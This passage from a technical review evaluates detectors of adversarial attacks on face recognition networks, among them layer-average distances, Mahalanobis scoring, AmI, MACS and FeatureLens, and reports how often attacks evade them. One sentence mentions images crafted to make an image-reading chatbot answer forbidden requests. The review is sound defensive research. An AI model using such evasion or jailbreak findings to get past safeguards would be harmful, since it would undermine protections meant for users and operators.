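|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDS | Grid lines | 84.4 | 68.4 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| | Bit flips | 85.4 | 92.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| | Forehead and brows | 84.4 | 92.9 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| | Eye band | 86.0 | 91.9 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| | Beard | 86.8 | 92.2 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| PaSC | Grid lines | 99.9 | 89.7 | 85.1 | 85.7 |
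| | Bit flips | 99.8 | 93.2 | 88.2 | 87.9 |
| | Forehead and brows | 99.8 | 81.7 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| | Eye band | 99.7 | 90.6 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| | Beard | 99.8 | 89.5 | 83.4 | 85.1 |

With VGG-Face, the detector is almost perfect on PaSC, where it wrongly flags about five of 2,344 clean photographs. On MEDS, it wrongly flags more than 60 of the 429 clean photographs in each test.

Goswami and colleagues favour the explanation that LightCNN scores lower on PaSC because it has fewer layers and so gives the SVM fewer distances. This doesn't fit the rest of the table, since on MEDS LightCNN beats VGG-Face on four of the five distortions with the same 13 distances.

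On MEDS, the detector performs worst on the grid, which is also the distortion that harmed LightCNN's recognition least there. Perhaps the thin lines faded when the larger MEDS images shrank to the network's input size, which would make the grid both harder to detect and less harmful.

The other two detectors' scores rise and fall with the layer-average detector's scores on LightCNN. All three drop on MEDS grids and PaSC forehead masks, but the layer-average detector's scores on VGG-Face do not. This would make sense if the other two detectors were also run on LightCNN, and the fair comparison would then be with the LightCNN scores. The layer-average detector leads the better of the two by 3 to 13 percentage points with LightCNN, and by up to 22 with VGG-Face.

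Neither competing method was designed for this kind of damage. Smoothing doesn't remove a black band, so there is little reason to expect adaptive noise reduction to detect it. The comparison shows that layer averages work better for large visible distortions, but not that they detect attacks better in general.

### Simpler features and other distances

A black grid or a beard-shaped mask makes a photograph look bad, so a program that rates image quality might detect the distortion without a face network. Goswami and colleagues tested this by training the SVM on the same photographs with a single quality score instead of the layer distances. A face-specific quality measure ranged from 53.5% to 61.8%, depending on the distortion and collection. BIQI, a general measure based on wavelets, ranged from 47.4% to 66.6%. SSEQ, which uses local frequencies and entropy, ranged from 16.1% to 51.4%.

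SSEQ's accuracy of 16.1% is far worse than guessing. It did separate PaSC's clean photographs from the bit-flipped ones, since swapping its two answers would give 83.9%. The SVM had learned from Multi-PIE which scores indicate distortion, and on PaSC that relation was reversed. The quality measures therefore failed at least partly because the rule learned from studio photographs did not hold for snapshots. Goswami and colleagues noticed a related weakness, that the quality-based models classified poor but unaltered PaSC images as distorted.

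They also trained an SVM on two standard descriptions of image texture, LBP and DSIFT, and it was at least 25% less accurate than the one trained on layer distances. Replacing the SVM with a small neural network lowered accuracy by 20% to 30%. That gap is surprisingly large for a problem with at most 20 inputs, and it may reflect how well each classifier was tuned more than which is better suited to the task.

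Sequential feature selection was used to find out how many layers the detector needs. It picks layers by how well an SVM classifies with each subset. The table gives average accuracy over the five distortions for VGG-Face, and the bottom row averages the results above it.

| Distances given to the SVM | MEDS | PaSC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | 95.8% |
| 6 | 81.7% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 85.4% | 99.8% |

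One well-chosen layer provides most of the detection accuracy. On PaSC, a single VGG-Face distance has a higher average accuracy than LightCNN's 13 distances achieve on any distortion, which is further evidence that LightCNN's depth does not explain its lower accuracy. The remaining layers are still useful in practice because they reduce the number of clean PaSC photographs wrongly flagged from about 98 to about five.

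This result also suggests that the detector responds to a fairly crude signal. One number per photograph can separate clean from distorted photographs in 95.8% of cases, so the distortions must shift a large share of that layer's units at once. A small perturbation aimed at the similarity score would not necessarily shift so many units.

Goswami and colleagues then replaced the Canberra distance with the $\ell_1$ distance, the $\ell_2$ (Euclidean) distance and cosine distance. On MEDS, Canberra was at least 4.6% more accurate than any of them. The three-unit example suggests a reason. Leave the first two activations at 2 and 0 and let the last one rise from 5 to 8:

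| Distance from the average (1, 0.5, 5) | Activations (2, 0, 5) | Activations (2, 0, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| $\ell_1$ | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1.12 | 3.20 |

A single strong unit nearly triples the $\ell_2$ distance but raises the Canberra distance by only a sixth. The strongest units in a face network probably vary widely from person to person, since the network has learned to tell people apart. If those units dominated the distance, it would partly measure who is in the photograph, which would obscure any signs of distortion.

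### Learned perturbations and unseen attacks

Visible distortions are easy to detect, so the group also trained and tested the detector on DeepFool, universal perturbations, the Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$ attack and the elastic-net attack. For DeepFool, the 2018 paper by Goswami and colleagues describes a training set of 3,360 rows instead of 20,000, with a clean and a perturbed version of five photographs of each of 336 people.

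When the SVM had seen the type of attack in training, the detector beat both competitors by at least 11% on every attack except DeepFool on MEDS, where it led by just over 3%. Goswami and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to MEDS's better image quality. The DeepFool perturbations hardly affected recognition there, so missing them would have done an operator almost no harm. Detection matters more on PaSC, where DeepFool nearly halved VGG-Face's GAR and the detector led by at least 11%. The accuracy figure counts every perturbed image equally, whether or not the perturbation changed a match.

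An operator rarely knows which attack to expect. The unseen-attack test in the 2019 article by Goswami and colleagues simulates this by leaving one type of alteration out of the training data and testing the detector on it. The five visible distortions appear to count as one type. The network is VGG-Face, and training again uses only Multi-PIE.

| Left out of training | Layer averages, MEDS | Layer averages, PaSC | Adaptive noise reduction, MEDS | Adaptive noise reduction, PaSC | Bayesian uncertainty, MEDS | Bayesian uncertainty, PaSC |
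|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.1% | 50.6% | 38.9% | 34.1% | 38.2% | 34.4% |
| Universal | 53.4% | 63.2% | 41.3% | 47.1% | 40.8% | 46.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$ | 55.5% | 63.6% | 39.2% | 40.1% | 38.6% | 39.2% |
| Elastic-net | 59.2% | 62.7% | 41.5% | 42.2% | 40.6% | 42.1% |
| Visible distortions | 58.1% | 53.9% | 38.9% | 32.8% | 37.6% | 32.2% |

Goswami and colleagues conclude that their detector generalises better than the others because it leads them by at least 12 percentage points on MEDS and 16 on PaSC. They report similar results on MBGC. But if half the test images are clean, as in the other tests, its accuracy ranges from no better than guessing to 13.6 points better. On the 4,688 PaSC images, random guessing would often score a point above or below 50%, so the detector's 50.6% for DeepFool is no evidence that it can detect that attack.

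The lead over the other two detectors is also weak evidence of generalisation, because all 20 of their results are below 50%. A detector with no information would score about 50%, so these two must have learned a pattern that was reversed on new attacks, much like SSEQ on PaSC. Nobody could know in advance to swap their answers, but if these accuracies are also at the equal error rate, doing so for adaptive noise reduction would give 65.9% for DeepFool on PaSC, well above the 50.6% from layer averages.

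The left-out attacks were somewhat similar to attacks in the training data. The elastic-net attack is the Carlini-Wagner attack with one extra term, and the universal perturbation is built up from DeepFool steps. When the SVM was trained without the Carlini-Wagner attack, the training data still included the elastic-net attack, yet accuracy was only 55.5% on MEDS and 63.6% on PaSC.

The bottom row is the most informative. Using the same 20 distances, the SVM identifies the visible distortions on PaSC with 99.8% accuracy when it has trained on them, but with 53.9% when it has trained only on learned perturbations. A black band across the eyes is a much larger disturbance than anything DeepFool adds, so a detector that flagged any large deviation from the average should have caught it easily. The SVM apparently learned the pattern of distances specific to each kind of alteration.

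Later work supports this reading. In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) list the layer-average detector among existing methods that need ready-made attacks for training, and they argue that such detectors tend to overfit to those attacks. To demonstrate this, they trained an ordinary image classifier to distinguish clean faces from faces altered by FGSM, the single-step gradient attack. It failed to detect PGD, which repeats almost the same step many times. The classifier used pixels instead of hidden layers, so the experiment doesn't test Goswami's method directly, but it shows that a small change to an attack can evade a detector trained on the original version.

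For their own detector, Deb and colleagues trained a generator that keeps producing new and varied perturbations. They report accuracies of 98.73% to 99.81%, depending on the image collection, on six attack types that were not in the detector's training data. This suggests that variety in the training examples matters a great deal. The Multi-PIE training set, by contrast, had 2,000 examples of each visible distortion but only a few kinds.

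Members of the original group later made a similar point in *DAMAD* (Agarwal, Goswami and colleagues, 2022), which describes existing detectors as generally dependent on the network, its training objective or the image collection. Their own detector combines an autoencoder's embedding with texture statistics from convolutional networks. They tested it on new image collections, attacks and architectures, using nearly a quarter of a million clean and altered images.

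### Attacks or unfamiliar photographs

Goswami and colleagues found that the detector wrongly flagged unaltered photographs taken in very bright or dim light, as well as some of exceptionally poor quality. They give this as one reason the detector was less accurate on MEDS, which has more extreme lighting than PaSC.

The Canberra formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an exactly average face appears in dim light and every activation in a layer falls to half its usual value. Each unit then adds

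$$\frac{|0.5\mu-\mu|}{0.5\mu+\mu}=\frac13$$

A layer of 100,000 active units would have a distance of about 33,000 from its average even though nobody had altered the picture. Dimming may also push weak activations below zero, where ReLU sets them to zero and each adds 1 to the distance. Very strong light can have a similar effect by washing out the edges that filters respond to.

Halving every activation does not change the cosine distance, because the response still points in the same direction. But Canberra distance worked better than cosine distance on MEDS, so uniform dimming is probably not the main source of errors. Light from one side, or light so strong that detail disappears, changes the pattern of activations as well as their size, which would change the cosine distance.

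The MEDS results for VGG-Face fit the explanation based on lighting. Its accuracies on the five distortions lie within 2.4 percentage points of one another, even though some of the distortions, such as the beard mask and flipped bits, have little in common. We would expect this if most of the errors came from the same badly lit clean photographs, whose scores overlap with those of any distorted image. LightCNN scores above 91% on four of the five distortions, so lighting must affect its layers less.

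The detector may raise these false alarms because it flags anything unlike a Multi-PIE studio photograph. If so, it should also flag many of the clean consumer snapshots in PaSC. At first sight, its near-perfect accuracy on PaSC seems to rule this out.

Goswami and colleagues set the threshold at the equal error rate, so it depends on the scores of the test images. If every PaSC photograph scored higher than every Multi-PIE photograph, the threshold would rise too and the accuracy would stay the same. The result therefore shows that distorted PaSC images score higher than clean PaSC images, but not that a threshold chosen on Multi-PIE would work at an airport gate with different cameras and lighting. The operator would need clean and distorted examples from that gate to set a threshold, and would then have to deal with the rarity of real attacks.

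The detector missed the black bands in the unseen-attack test, which suggests that it does not simply flag anything unfamiliar. It probably flags the kinds of alteration it was trained on, along with ordinary photographs that happen to disturb the layers in a similar way. Images in either group need not be attacks. The DeepFool images from MEDS were perturbed but did not mislead the network, and a real passport photograph with a scratched laminate may resemble a grid-line distortion.

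Two controls would make this clearer. One is to darken, brighten or recompress clean photographs and count how many the detector flags at a fixed threshold. The other is to add random noise of the same size as a learned perturbation, since such noise rarely changes the network's answer. If the detector flagged random noise as often as it flagged DeepFool, it would be detecting noise in general rather than the attack. Neither control tests the detector against an attacker who knows the layer averages and keeps the distances normal while changing the match.

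### IBM's patent

IBM applied for a US patent on the detector on 1 February 2018. The application, *Identifying Artificial Artifacts in Input Data to Detect Adversarial Attacks* (Goswami, Pankanti and colleagues, 2019), claims the same sequence of averaging each layer, measuring the distances and training a classifier on them. Its description also allows cosine, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each value normally varies and how the values vary together, so it would make the detector more tolerant of units that fluctuate widely between ordinary faces. However, it is hard to calculate for a layer with many thousands of units.

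Face recognition and the SVM appear only in narrower, dependent claims. Other dependent claims extend the method to recordings of speech and to text in which someone has altered the writing style. IBM wanted to protect these uses, but the application's experiments cover only face images, so they provide no evidence that the method works on sound or text. The application also lists possible responses to an alarm, such as logging the event, refusing to process the input, shutting down a connected system or running that system under more cautious rules. At a border gate, a cautious rule could mean sending the traveller to an officer.

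The patent office granted the application in March 2021 under the same title (Goswami, Pankanti and colleagues, 2021). According to Patent Leaderboard's *Mayank Vatsa*, a page on one of the inventors, a companion patent for reducing false recognition when a network receives altered images followed in September 2023.

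## Other detectors that read hidden layers

The layer-average detector by Goswami and colleagues reduces each hidden layer to one distance, which doesn't show which units an attack has disturbed. Other detectors keep more information, such as the activations themselves or their distances from particular people. The extra detail may reveal smaller disturbances, but it can also make a detector depend more on one network or on the attacks in its training data.

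### Classifiers trained on activations

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues attached a small detection network to a hidden layer of an image classifier. This network takes all of the layer's activations and estimates the probability that the image is an attack. The system flags the image if this probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. Metzen and colleagues trained the detection network on clean and attacked images and left the classifier unchanged. Such a detector can learn that a disturbance matters in some filters and not in others, a distinction that is lost when each layer is reduced to a single distance. However, it can also learn features that are specific to the attacks in its training data.

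SafetyNet, which Lu and colleagues published the same year, rounds the activations of late layers before classifying the image. It compares each ReLU output with a few fixed thresholds and replaces it with a code for the interval it falls in. With a single threshold of 0.3, the activations 0, 0.2 and 1.7 become 0, 0 and 1. An SVM then uses all the codes together to classify the image as clean or attacked. A tiny change in an activation usually leaves its code the same, so an attacker has almost no gradient to follow. However, the rounding also discards information about how large a disturbance was.

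A later method, HSGL, records only whether each ReLU is on or off. It counts the units that differ between two images and groups images with similar patterns. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested HSGL on four kinds of attack on everyday photographs. It classified 98.1% to 98.9% of images correctly when trained on the same kind of attack. On other kinds, its average accuracy was 84.4% to 85.7%, depending on the training attack.

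### Distances to known examples

Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours, from 2018, needs no attacked images for training. It stores each layer's activations for the network's training images. For a new image $x$, it finds the $k$ stored images with the most similar activations at each layer and counts those whose label differs from the network's answer $c$:

$$\alpha(x,c)=\sum_i \#\{\text{neighbours of } x \text{ at layer } i \text{ with a label other than } c\}$$

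Suppose $k$ is 5, the detector reads three layers, and the network mistakes an altered photograph of Anna for Ben. None of the five neighbours shows Ben in the early layer, one does in the middle layer, and all five do in the last. The detector counts the neighbours that don't show Ben, which gives 5 + 4 + 0 = 9, and compares this with the counts for a separate set of clean photographs. If only 2% of them reach 9, the answer has a credibility of 0.02, and a system with a threshold of 0.05 rejects it. The drawback is that the detector has to search the training photographs at every layer, and for VGG-Face there would be 2.6 million of them.

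Comparing an image with one average per class is much cheaper. Lee and colleagues did this in 2018 with the Mahalanobis distance. Let $h_i$ be the response of layer $i$ after averaging each filter's map to one number, $\mu_{ic}$ the mean response for class $c$, and $\Sigma_i$ the covariance matrix, which describes how responses vary and correlate within classes. The score for the layer is

$$M_i(x)=\min_c\,(h_i-\mu_{ic})^\top\,\Sigma_i^{-1}\,(h_i-\mu_{ic})$$

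If two uncorrelated units have variances of 1 and 100 and deviate from the nearest class mean by 3 and 10, the score is 9/1 + 100/100 = 10. The squared Euclidean distance would be 109, nearly all of it from the second unit, although 10 is only one standard deviation for that unit. Averaging the maps also keeps the covariance matrix manageable. A layer with 512 filters needs about 262,000 entries, whereas a layer with 100,000 separate units would need ten billion.

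A logistic regression combines the layers' scores in a weighted sum, converts the sum into a probability, and flags the image if the probability exceeds a threshold. Fitting the weights requires examples of attacks, so this detector can also end up specialised to those attacks.

Both methods rely on class labels, which a face matcher lacks, so somebody has to decide which people should serve as the reference points.

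### A face's path through the layers

In *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) used 500 people from VGGFace2, which has about 340 photographs of each person. Their recogniser was a 50-layer ResNet with 16 blocks. For each photograph, they averaged each filter's map at the end of every block to one number, then measured the distance from the resulting vector to a reference point for each person. The reference point was either the average of that person's vectors (the centroid) or the vector of their most central photograph (the medoid). The 16 × 500 = 8,000 distances describe the photograph's path through the network.

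A second, much smaller network uses the path to compute a score for whether the input is an attack. Massoli and colleagues tried a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which takes in all the distances at once, and an LSTM, which processes them block by block in order.

To train and test these detectors, they took ten clean photographs of each person and ten more to attack. They first turned the recogniser into a classifier of the 500 people and attacked it with the iterated sign method (BIM), its momentum version (MI-FGSM) and the Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$ attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier names any wrong person, while a targeted attack must make it name a particular wrong person chosen in advance. The table gives the AUROC with medoids and cosine distance, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

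| Detector | Attack type | BIM | MI-FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Targeted | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.904 |
| LSTM | Untargeted | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.599 |
| Plain network | Targeted | 0.890 | 0.940 | 0.668 |
| Plain network | Untargeted | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.460 |

Untargeted attacks are harder to detect, probably because they stop at the nearest wrong person and barely change the path. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation, is the hardest to detect. The figures for the other two attacks make detection look easier than it is, because they combine results for perturbation bounds from about 8/255 to 77/255, and noise of 77/255 would be plainly visible.

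Real face systems compare embeddings, so Massoli and colleagues also ran the feature-copying attack of Sabour and colleagues on the recogniser without its classification layer. The system identified each photograph as the person whose centroid was nearest to its embedding. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 5 out of 255, it produced the chosen wrong name in 95.6% of cases and some wrong name in 96.8%.

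They then used the same images for verification, with a similarity threshold of 0.448 set at the equal error rate. The table shows the share of pairs that produce the result the attacker wants, before and after the attack.

| Attack | Impersonation, before and after | Dodging, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature copying, targeted | 4.0% → 92.8% | 5.4% → 18.9% |
| Feature copying, untargeted | 19.9% → 81.5% | 4.1% → 9.9% |
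| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 50.5% → 34.9% | 4.0% → 17.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 8.0% → 9.3% | 4.0% → 6.2% |

Copying features is clearly the better way to impersonate someone. The untargeted version starts from 19.9% because the nearest wrong person often already looks like the attacker. However, 50.5% of those pairs of strangers matched before any attack, at a threshold that should accept only about one in twenty, so the fall to 34.9% is hard to interpret.

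The low dodging rates are weak evidence of how hard dodging is, because the attack stopped as soon as another person's centroid was nearest, whether or not the score against the attacker's own record had fallen below the threshold.

Massoli and colleagues also tested their detectors, trained only on the classifier attacks, on the feature-copying images. For targeted attacks, the AUROC was between 0.908 and 0.980, depending on the detector and the bound. They take this as a sign that attacks with different goals disturb the inner layers in similar ways. For untargeted attacks, the AUROC was between 0.467 and 0.700, and the LSTM with cosine distance, the best detector in the earlier tests, scored only 0.530 to 0.573. The evidence for a general detector is therefore good for attacks that impersonate a specific person and poor for attacks that aim for any wrong identity. The paper reports the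 attacks' success rates on the verification pairs but gives no separate detection figures for them.

The detector's training and test photographs also show the same 500 people. Adding a person changes the number of distances, so the detector has to be retrained. A traveller who is not one of the reference people would have an unusual path even without an attack, and Massoli and colleagues didn't test how many such travellers the detector would flag.

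### Neurons tied to facial features

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes AmI, a detector that needs no attacked images for training. It finds the neurons in VGG-Face that respond to the eyes, nose or mouth, and treats the network's answer as suspicious if it depends mainly on other neurons.

To find the neurons for the nose, they paste other people's noses onto a photograph $x$ and record how much each neuron's activation changes. (In the convolutional layers, a "neuron" here is a whole filter.) They then do the reverse and paste the original nose onto other people's faces. With $f_j$ for the activation of neuron $j$, the neuron counts as a "witness" for the nose if

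$$|f_j(x)-f_j(x_{\text{other nose}})|>m_1\quad\text{and}\quad|f_j(x)-f_j(x_{\text{same nose}})|\le m_2$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the median changes in that layer. Ten photographs are enough to settle the choice. Each condition by itself keeps about half of a layer, but fewer than 20 neurons in any layer satisfy both. Presumably a filter that varies a lot between faces does so whichever part of the face stays the same.

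Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from the witnesses alone whether a picture contained a given facial feature. It was right in 93.5% to 99.0% of cases on the VGG-Face image collection, compared with 83.0% to 95.5% for a classifier that used the network's face descriptor layer. This shows that the witnesses respond to the presence of a nose, for example, but recognition depends on the nose's shape.

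AmI then runs each photograph through the network a second time with altered activations. Let $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $v_{\min}$ be the mean, standard deviation and minimum of the witness activations in a layer. A witness with activation $v$ becomes stronger, and any other neuron with an activation above $\mu$ becomes weaker:

$$v'_{\text{witness}}=1.15\,v+\Big(1-e^{-(v-v_{\min})/60\sigma}\Big)v,\qquad v'_{\text{other}}=e^{-(v-\mu)/100\sigma}\,v$$

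AmI strengthens every witness neuron by at least 15%. It weakens the other neurons only slightly, with a neuron ten standard deviations above $\mu$ losing less than 10%, but the changes add up from layer to layer. In the pooling layers, AmI also trims the edges of the other neurons' maps and stretches the rest back to full size. For example, it trims a 28 by 28 map to 24 by 24 before stretching it back.

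The decision rule is simple. If the two runs name different people, AmI flags the photograph.

Tao and colleagues compared AmI with feature squeezing, a method by Xu and colleagues. Like adaptive noise reduction, feature squeezing checks whether smoothing or simplifying the image changes the network's output. Tao's team made 100 attacked images for each untargeted attack. For each targeted attack, they used two ways of choosing the target and made 100 images with each.

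| Attack on VGG-Face | Flagged by AmI | Flagged by feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 97–98% | 71–77% |
| Printed-glasses pattern | 85% | 58–73% |
| Carlini-Wagner $\ell_0$ (few pixels) | 91–95% | 65–68% |
| Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$ | 99% | 50–60% |
| Carlini-Wagner $\ell_\infty$ | 97–100% | 37–42% |
| FGSM | 91% | 36% |
| BIM | 90% | 20% |
| None (clean photographs) | 9.9% | 23.3% |

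AmI caught 94% of the attacks on average, while feature squeezing caught 55%. AmI also wrongly flagged 9.0% of 1,000 photographs from CelebA, a separate collection. At that rate, an airport using AmI would send roughly one in ten honest travellers to an officer.

It's less clear that the facial features explain AmI's success. With weakening and trimming alone, AmI caught 89% of attacks and wrongly flagged 7.9% of clean photographs. With strengthening alone, it caught 58% and wrongly flagged 2.3%. Most of the detection therefore comes from disturbing the non-witness neurons, which are the great majority, and this may work much like blurring the image.

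Choosing witnesses carefully mainly reduces false alarms on clean photographs. Without the nose witnesses, AmI still caught 93% of attacks, but its false alarm rate rose to 27.4%. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen witnesses would show how much the link to facial features matters.

A later evaluation disputed AmI's robustness. Tao and colleagues tested AmI on VGG-Face as a classifier with a fixed list of names. They did not try it in a matcher, where it would instead have to compare two match decisions.

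### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Newer hidden-layer detectors are designed to need less computation, transfer more easily and be harder to evade. None of the three described below was tested on faces.

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) presents MACS, a method that checks whether a network's layers agree with its final answer in the usual way. MACS compresses the input to each layer into a short vector and assigns the vector to clusters learned from the training images. It then uses the share of each class in those clusters to estimate how the image would be classified using that layer alone.

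These estimates form a table $G$ with one column per layer. For each class $c$, MACS builds a typical table $P^c$ from training images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence. The score is the cosine similarity between $G$ and the typical table for the predicted class, and the system treats any image that scores below a threshold as untrustworthy. If the early layers usually confuse a class with others, its typical table includes that confusion, so the confusion does not lower a clean image's score.

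On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, MACS had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.95, depending on the network and attack. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of correctly classified clean images, MACS also accepted 73% of images attacked with PGD on VGG16, a convolutional network, and 53% on a vision transformer.

A detector trained on one recogniser's activations may be useless when the operator upgrades to a new network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, try to carry the detector over to the new network. They summarise each of four stages of a network as a vector of 128 numbers and compute how similar the vectors are to each other. A small network then estimates the probability of an attack from the vectors and their similarities.

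For a new network, Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep this detector fixed and train only an adapter. The adapter converts the new network's activations into 128 numbers per stage and then corrects them slightly, using the old network's vectors for the same image as a guide. With $v^{\text{new}}$ and $v^{\text{old}}$ for the two vectors at one stage and $R$ for a small trained network, the corrected vector is

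$$\tilde v=v^{\text{new}}+0.1\,\tanh\big(R(v^{\text{new}},v^{\text{old}})\big)$$

The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so no number can move by more than 0.1.

The GraphRectify experiments covered three changes of network on two collections of everyday photographs and one of house numbers, with attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector. GraphRectify's average AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. Reusing the old detector without training an adapter gave 0.299, which is worse than guessing. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the untrained conversion was random when the two networks' layer sizes didn't match.

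GraphRectify's benefit depends on how much of the new network's training data the operator has. With 1%, starting from scratch was better (0.789 against 0.764), but from 5% upwards GraphRectify was ahead on average. GraphRectify also has to run both the old and new networks on every image, so the operator can't retire the old one.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses hidden layers only during training. The method keeps the classifier fixed and trains a copy of it, the verifier, to give the correct label for attacked images. For each class, it selects up to 256 activations that best separate real members of the class from attacks aimed at that class. The usual values of these activations form the class's signature. Training uses attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the verifier while matching the target class's signature.

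In use, the signatures are gone. If the classifier answers $\hat y$ and the verifier gives that answer the probability $p(\hat y\mid x)$, the score is

$$A(x)=1-p(\hat y\mid x)$$

The system rejects an image whose score is above the 95th percentile for clean images with the same answer. Under PGD attacks aimed at both networks, the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.81 on the three collections. At the chosen thresholds, 51% to 57% of successful attacks got past the verifier.

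The signatures did not help detection. Without them, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and from about 0.81 to 0.86 on the house numbers, although the verifier became less accurate on clean images. Nearly all the benefit came from training against attacks that target the verifier, since without that training the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.01. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also directly attacked a simplified Mahalanobis detector and a logistic regression on activations. Both detectors missed 97% to 100% of the attacks.

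### What access to hidden layers adds

A detector that doesn't read hidden layers is easier to install and doesn't need replacing with every new recogniser. The best way to judge whether it is much less accurate is to test both kinds on the same attacks. Capelli and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100 with a bound of 8/255, using only attacks that had changed a correct answer. The table gives the AUROC. The output-confidence detector flags answers to which the network gives a low probability. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector was trained on the three attacks not being tested.

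| Network | Attack | Output confidence | Feature squeezing | MACS | Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | Mahalanobis, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | BIM | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| | PGD | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| | DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Vision transformer | BIM | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
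| | PGD | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| | Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| | DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool stop just across the decision boundary, where the network's output confidence is low, so a detector can use that confidence to catch them. BIM and PGD continue until the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence, so output confidence can't be used to detect them. Hidden layers help most against these two attacks. Reading several layers also works better than reading one, at least on VGG16, where it improved the Mahalanobis detector's results on all four attacks.

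Feature squeezing, which doesn't read hidden layers, beat MACS on three of the four attacks when tested on VGG16. On the transformer, MACS did better on three of the four. MACS has a clearer advantage in speed. On VGG16, it added about 2.8 times the network's own running time, while feature squeezing added about 290 times, mostly because of one slow smoothing filter.

The advantage of hidden layers seems larger on faces. In VGG-Face experiments by Tao and colleagues, feature squeezing caught 20% of BIM attacks. They suspect that it removes fine detail that face recognition needs, which would also explain its many false alarms. However, Tao and colleagues were comparing it with AmI, their own detector, and Capelli and colleagues point out that feature squeezing depends on choosing filters to suit the attack.

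Feature squeezing still needs the network's output, but other detectors use only the picture. In 2018, four members of the Goswami group trained an SVM to detect universal perturbations from the principal components of face photographs, the few patterns of pixel values that account for most of the variation between images. It makes sense that a simple summary of the pixels can reveal a pattern that all the altered photographs share, but an attack computed separately for each face leaves no such pattern.

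FeatureLens, by Yang and colleagues, is a more general version of the idea. It describes an image with 51 numbers. Of these, 39 measure the strength and direction of brightness changes, nine measure how the image divides into coarse and fine detail, two describe edges and texture, and one measures how far the image lies from a set of normal images. A small standard classifier, such as an SVM or a set of decision trees, then labels the image as clean or attacked.

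With decision trees, FeatureLens was 99.5% to 99.9% accurate on attacks it had trained on. On other attacks, its average accuracy was 92.4% to 98.1%, compared with 84.4% to 85.7% for HSGL. This suggests that hidden layers aren't necessary for detecting unfamiliar attacks.

Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that a straight boundary can separate clean images from attacked ones using their 51 numbers. The proof constructs a boundary between one clean image and its attacked copy, which is possible for any two different points. It doesn't show that a single boundary works for all images, so the evidence for FeatureLens is experimental.

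Those experiments apparently changed the attack between training and testing but used the same kind of photograph. Accuracy also fell when the perturbations were subtler or of a different type. For images altered to make an image-reading chatbot answer forbidden requests, accuracy was 98.2% with no limit on the change and 86.8% when the change was limited to 16/255.

The image-quality scores that Goswami and colleagues tried failed when the kind of photograph changed. FeatureLens may have the same weakness because it measures similar properties, though more of them, and Yang and colleagues did not test it on faces. Alignment could also make detection less reliable by altering the fine detail that many of FeatureLens's 51 numbers describe.

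## Switching off the most disturbed filters

When a detector flags a photograph, the simplest response is to reject it. This prevents a wrong match, but it also turns away a traveller whose passport photograph merely has a scratched laminate. To avoid failing on more images, Goswami and colleagues tried to recognise the flagged faces. They suspected that some badly disturbed filters were distorting the whole embedding and that the network would do better without them. Their method, selective dropout, switches those filters off.

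### The procedure

Most of the work takes place before the system is in use. Goswami and colleagues distorted 10,000 Multi-PIE photographs in the same mix as for training the detector, and ran the clean and distorted versions of every face through the network. With $I_k$ for a distorted photograph, $I'_k$ for its clean version and $\phi_{ij}$ for the map from filter $j$ in layer $i$, the filter's score is

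$$\epsilon_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{10{,}000}\|\phi_{ij}(I_k)-\phi_{ij}(I'_k)\|$$

A filter gets a high score if its map changes a lot over the 10,000 pairs. A layer's score combines the scores of all its filters. The method selects the $\eta$ layers with the highest scores and, in each of them, sets the weights of the highest-scoring fraction $\kappa$ of filters to zero. A filter with zero weights produces the same output for every photograph, so it passes on neither the distortion nor any information about the face. If $\eta$ is 3, $\kappa$ is 0.05 and each selected layer has 512 filters, the method switches off about 77 filters. Goswami and colleagues tried a grid of values for $\eta$ and $\kappa$ on the training data and kept the values that gave the best verification performance.

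The detector checks each photograph first. Unflagged photographs keep their ordinary embeddings. If a photograph is flagged, the system smooths it with a 5 by 5 median filter and computes the embedding with the reduced network. The same filters are switched off for every flagged photograph, whatever is wrong with it.

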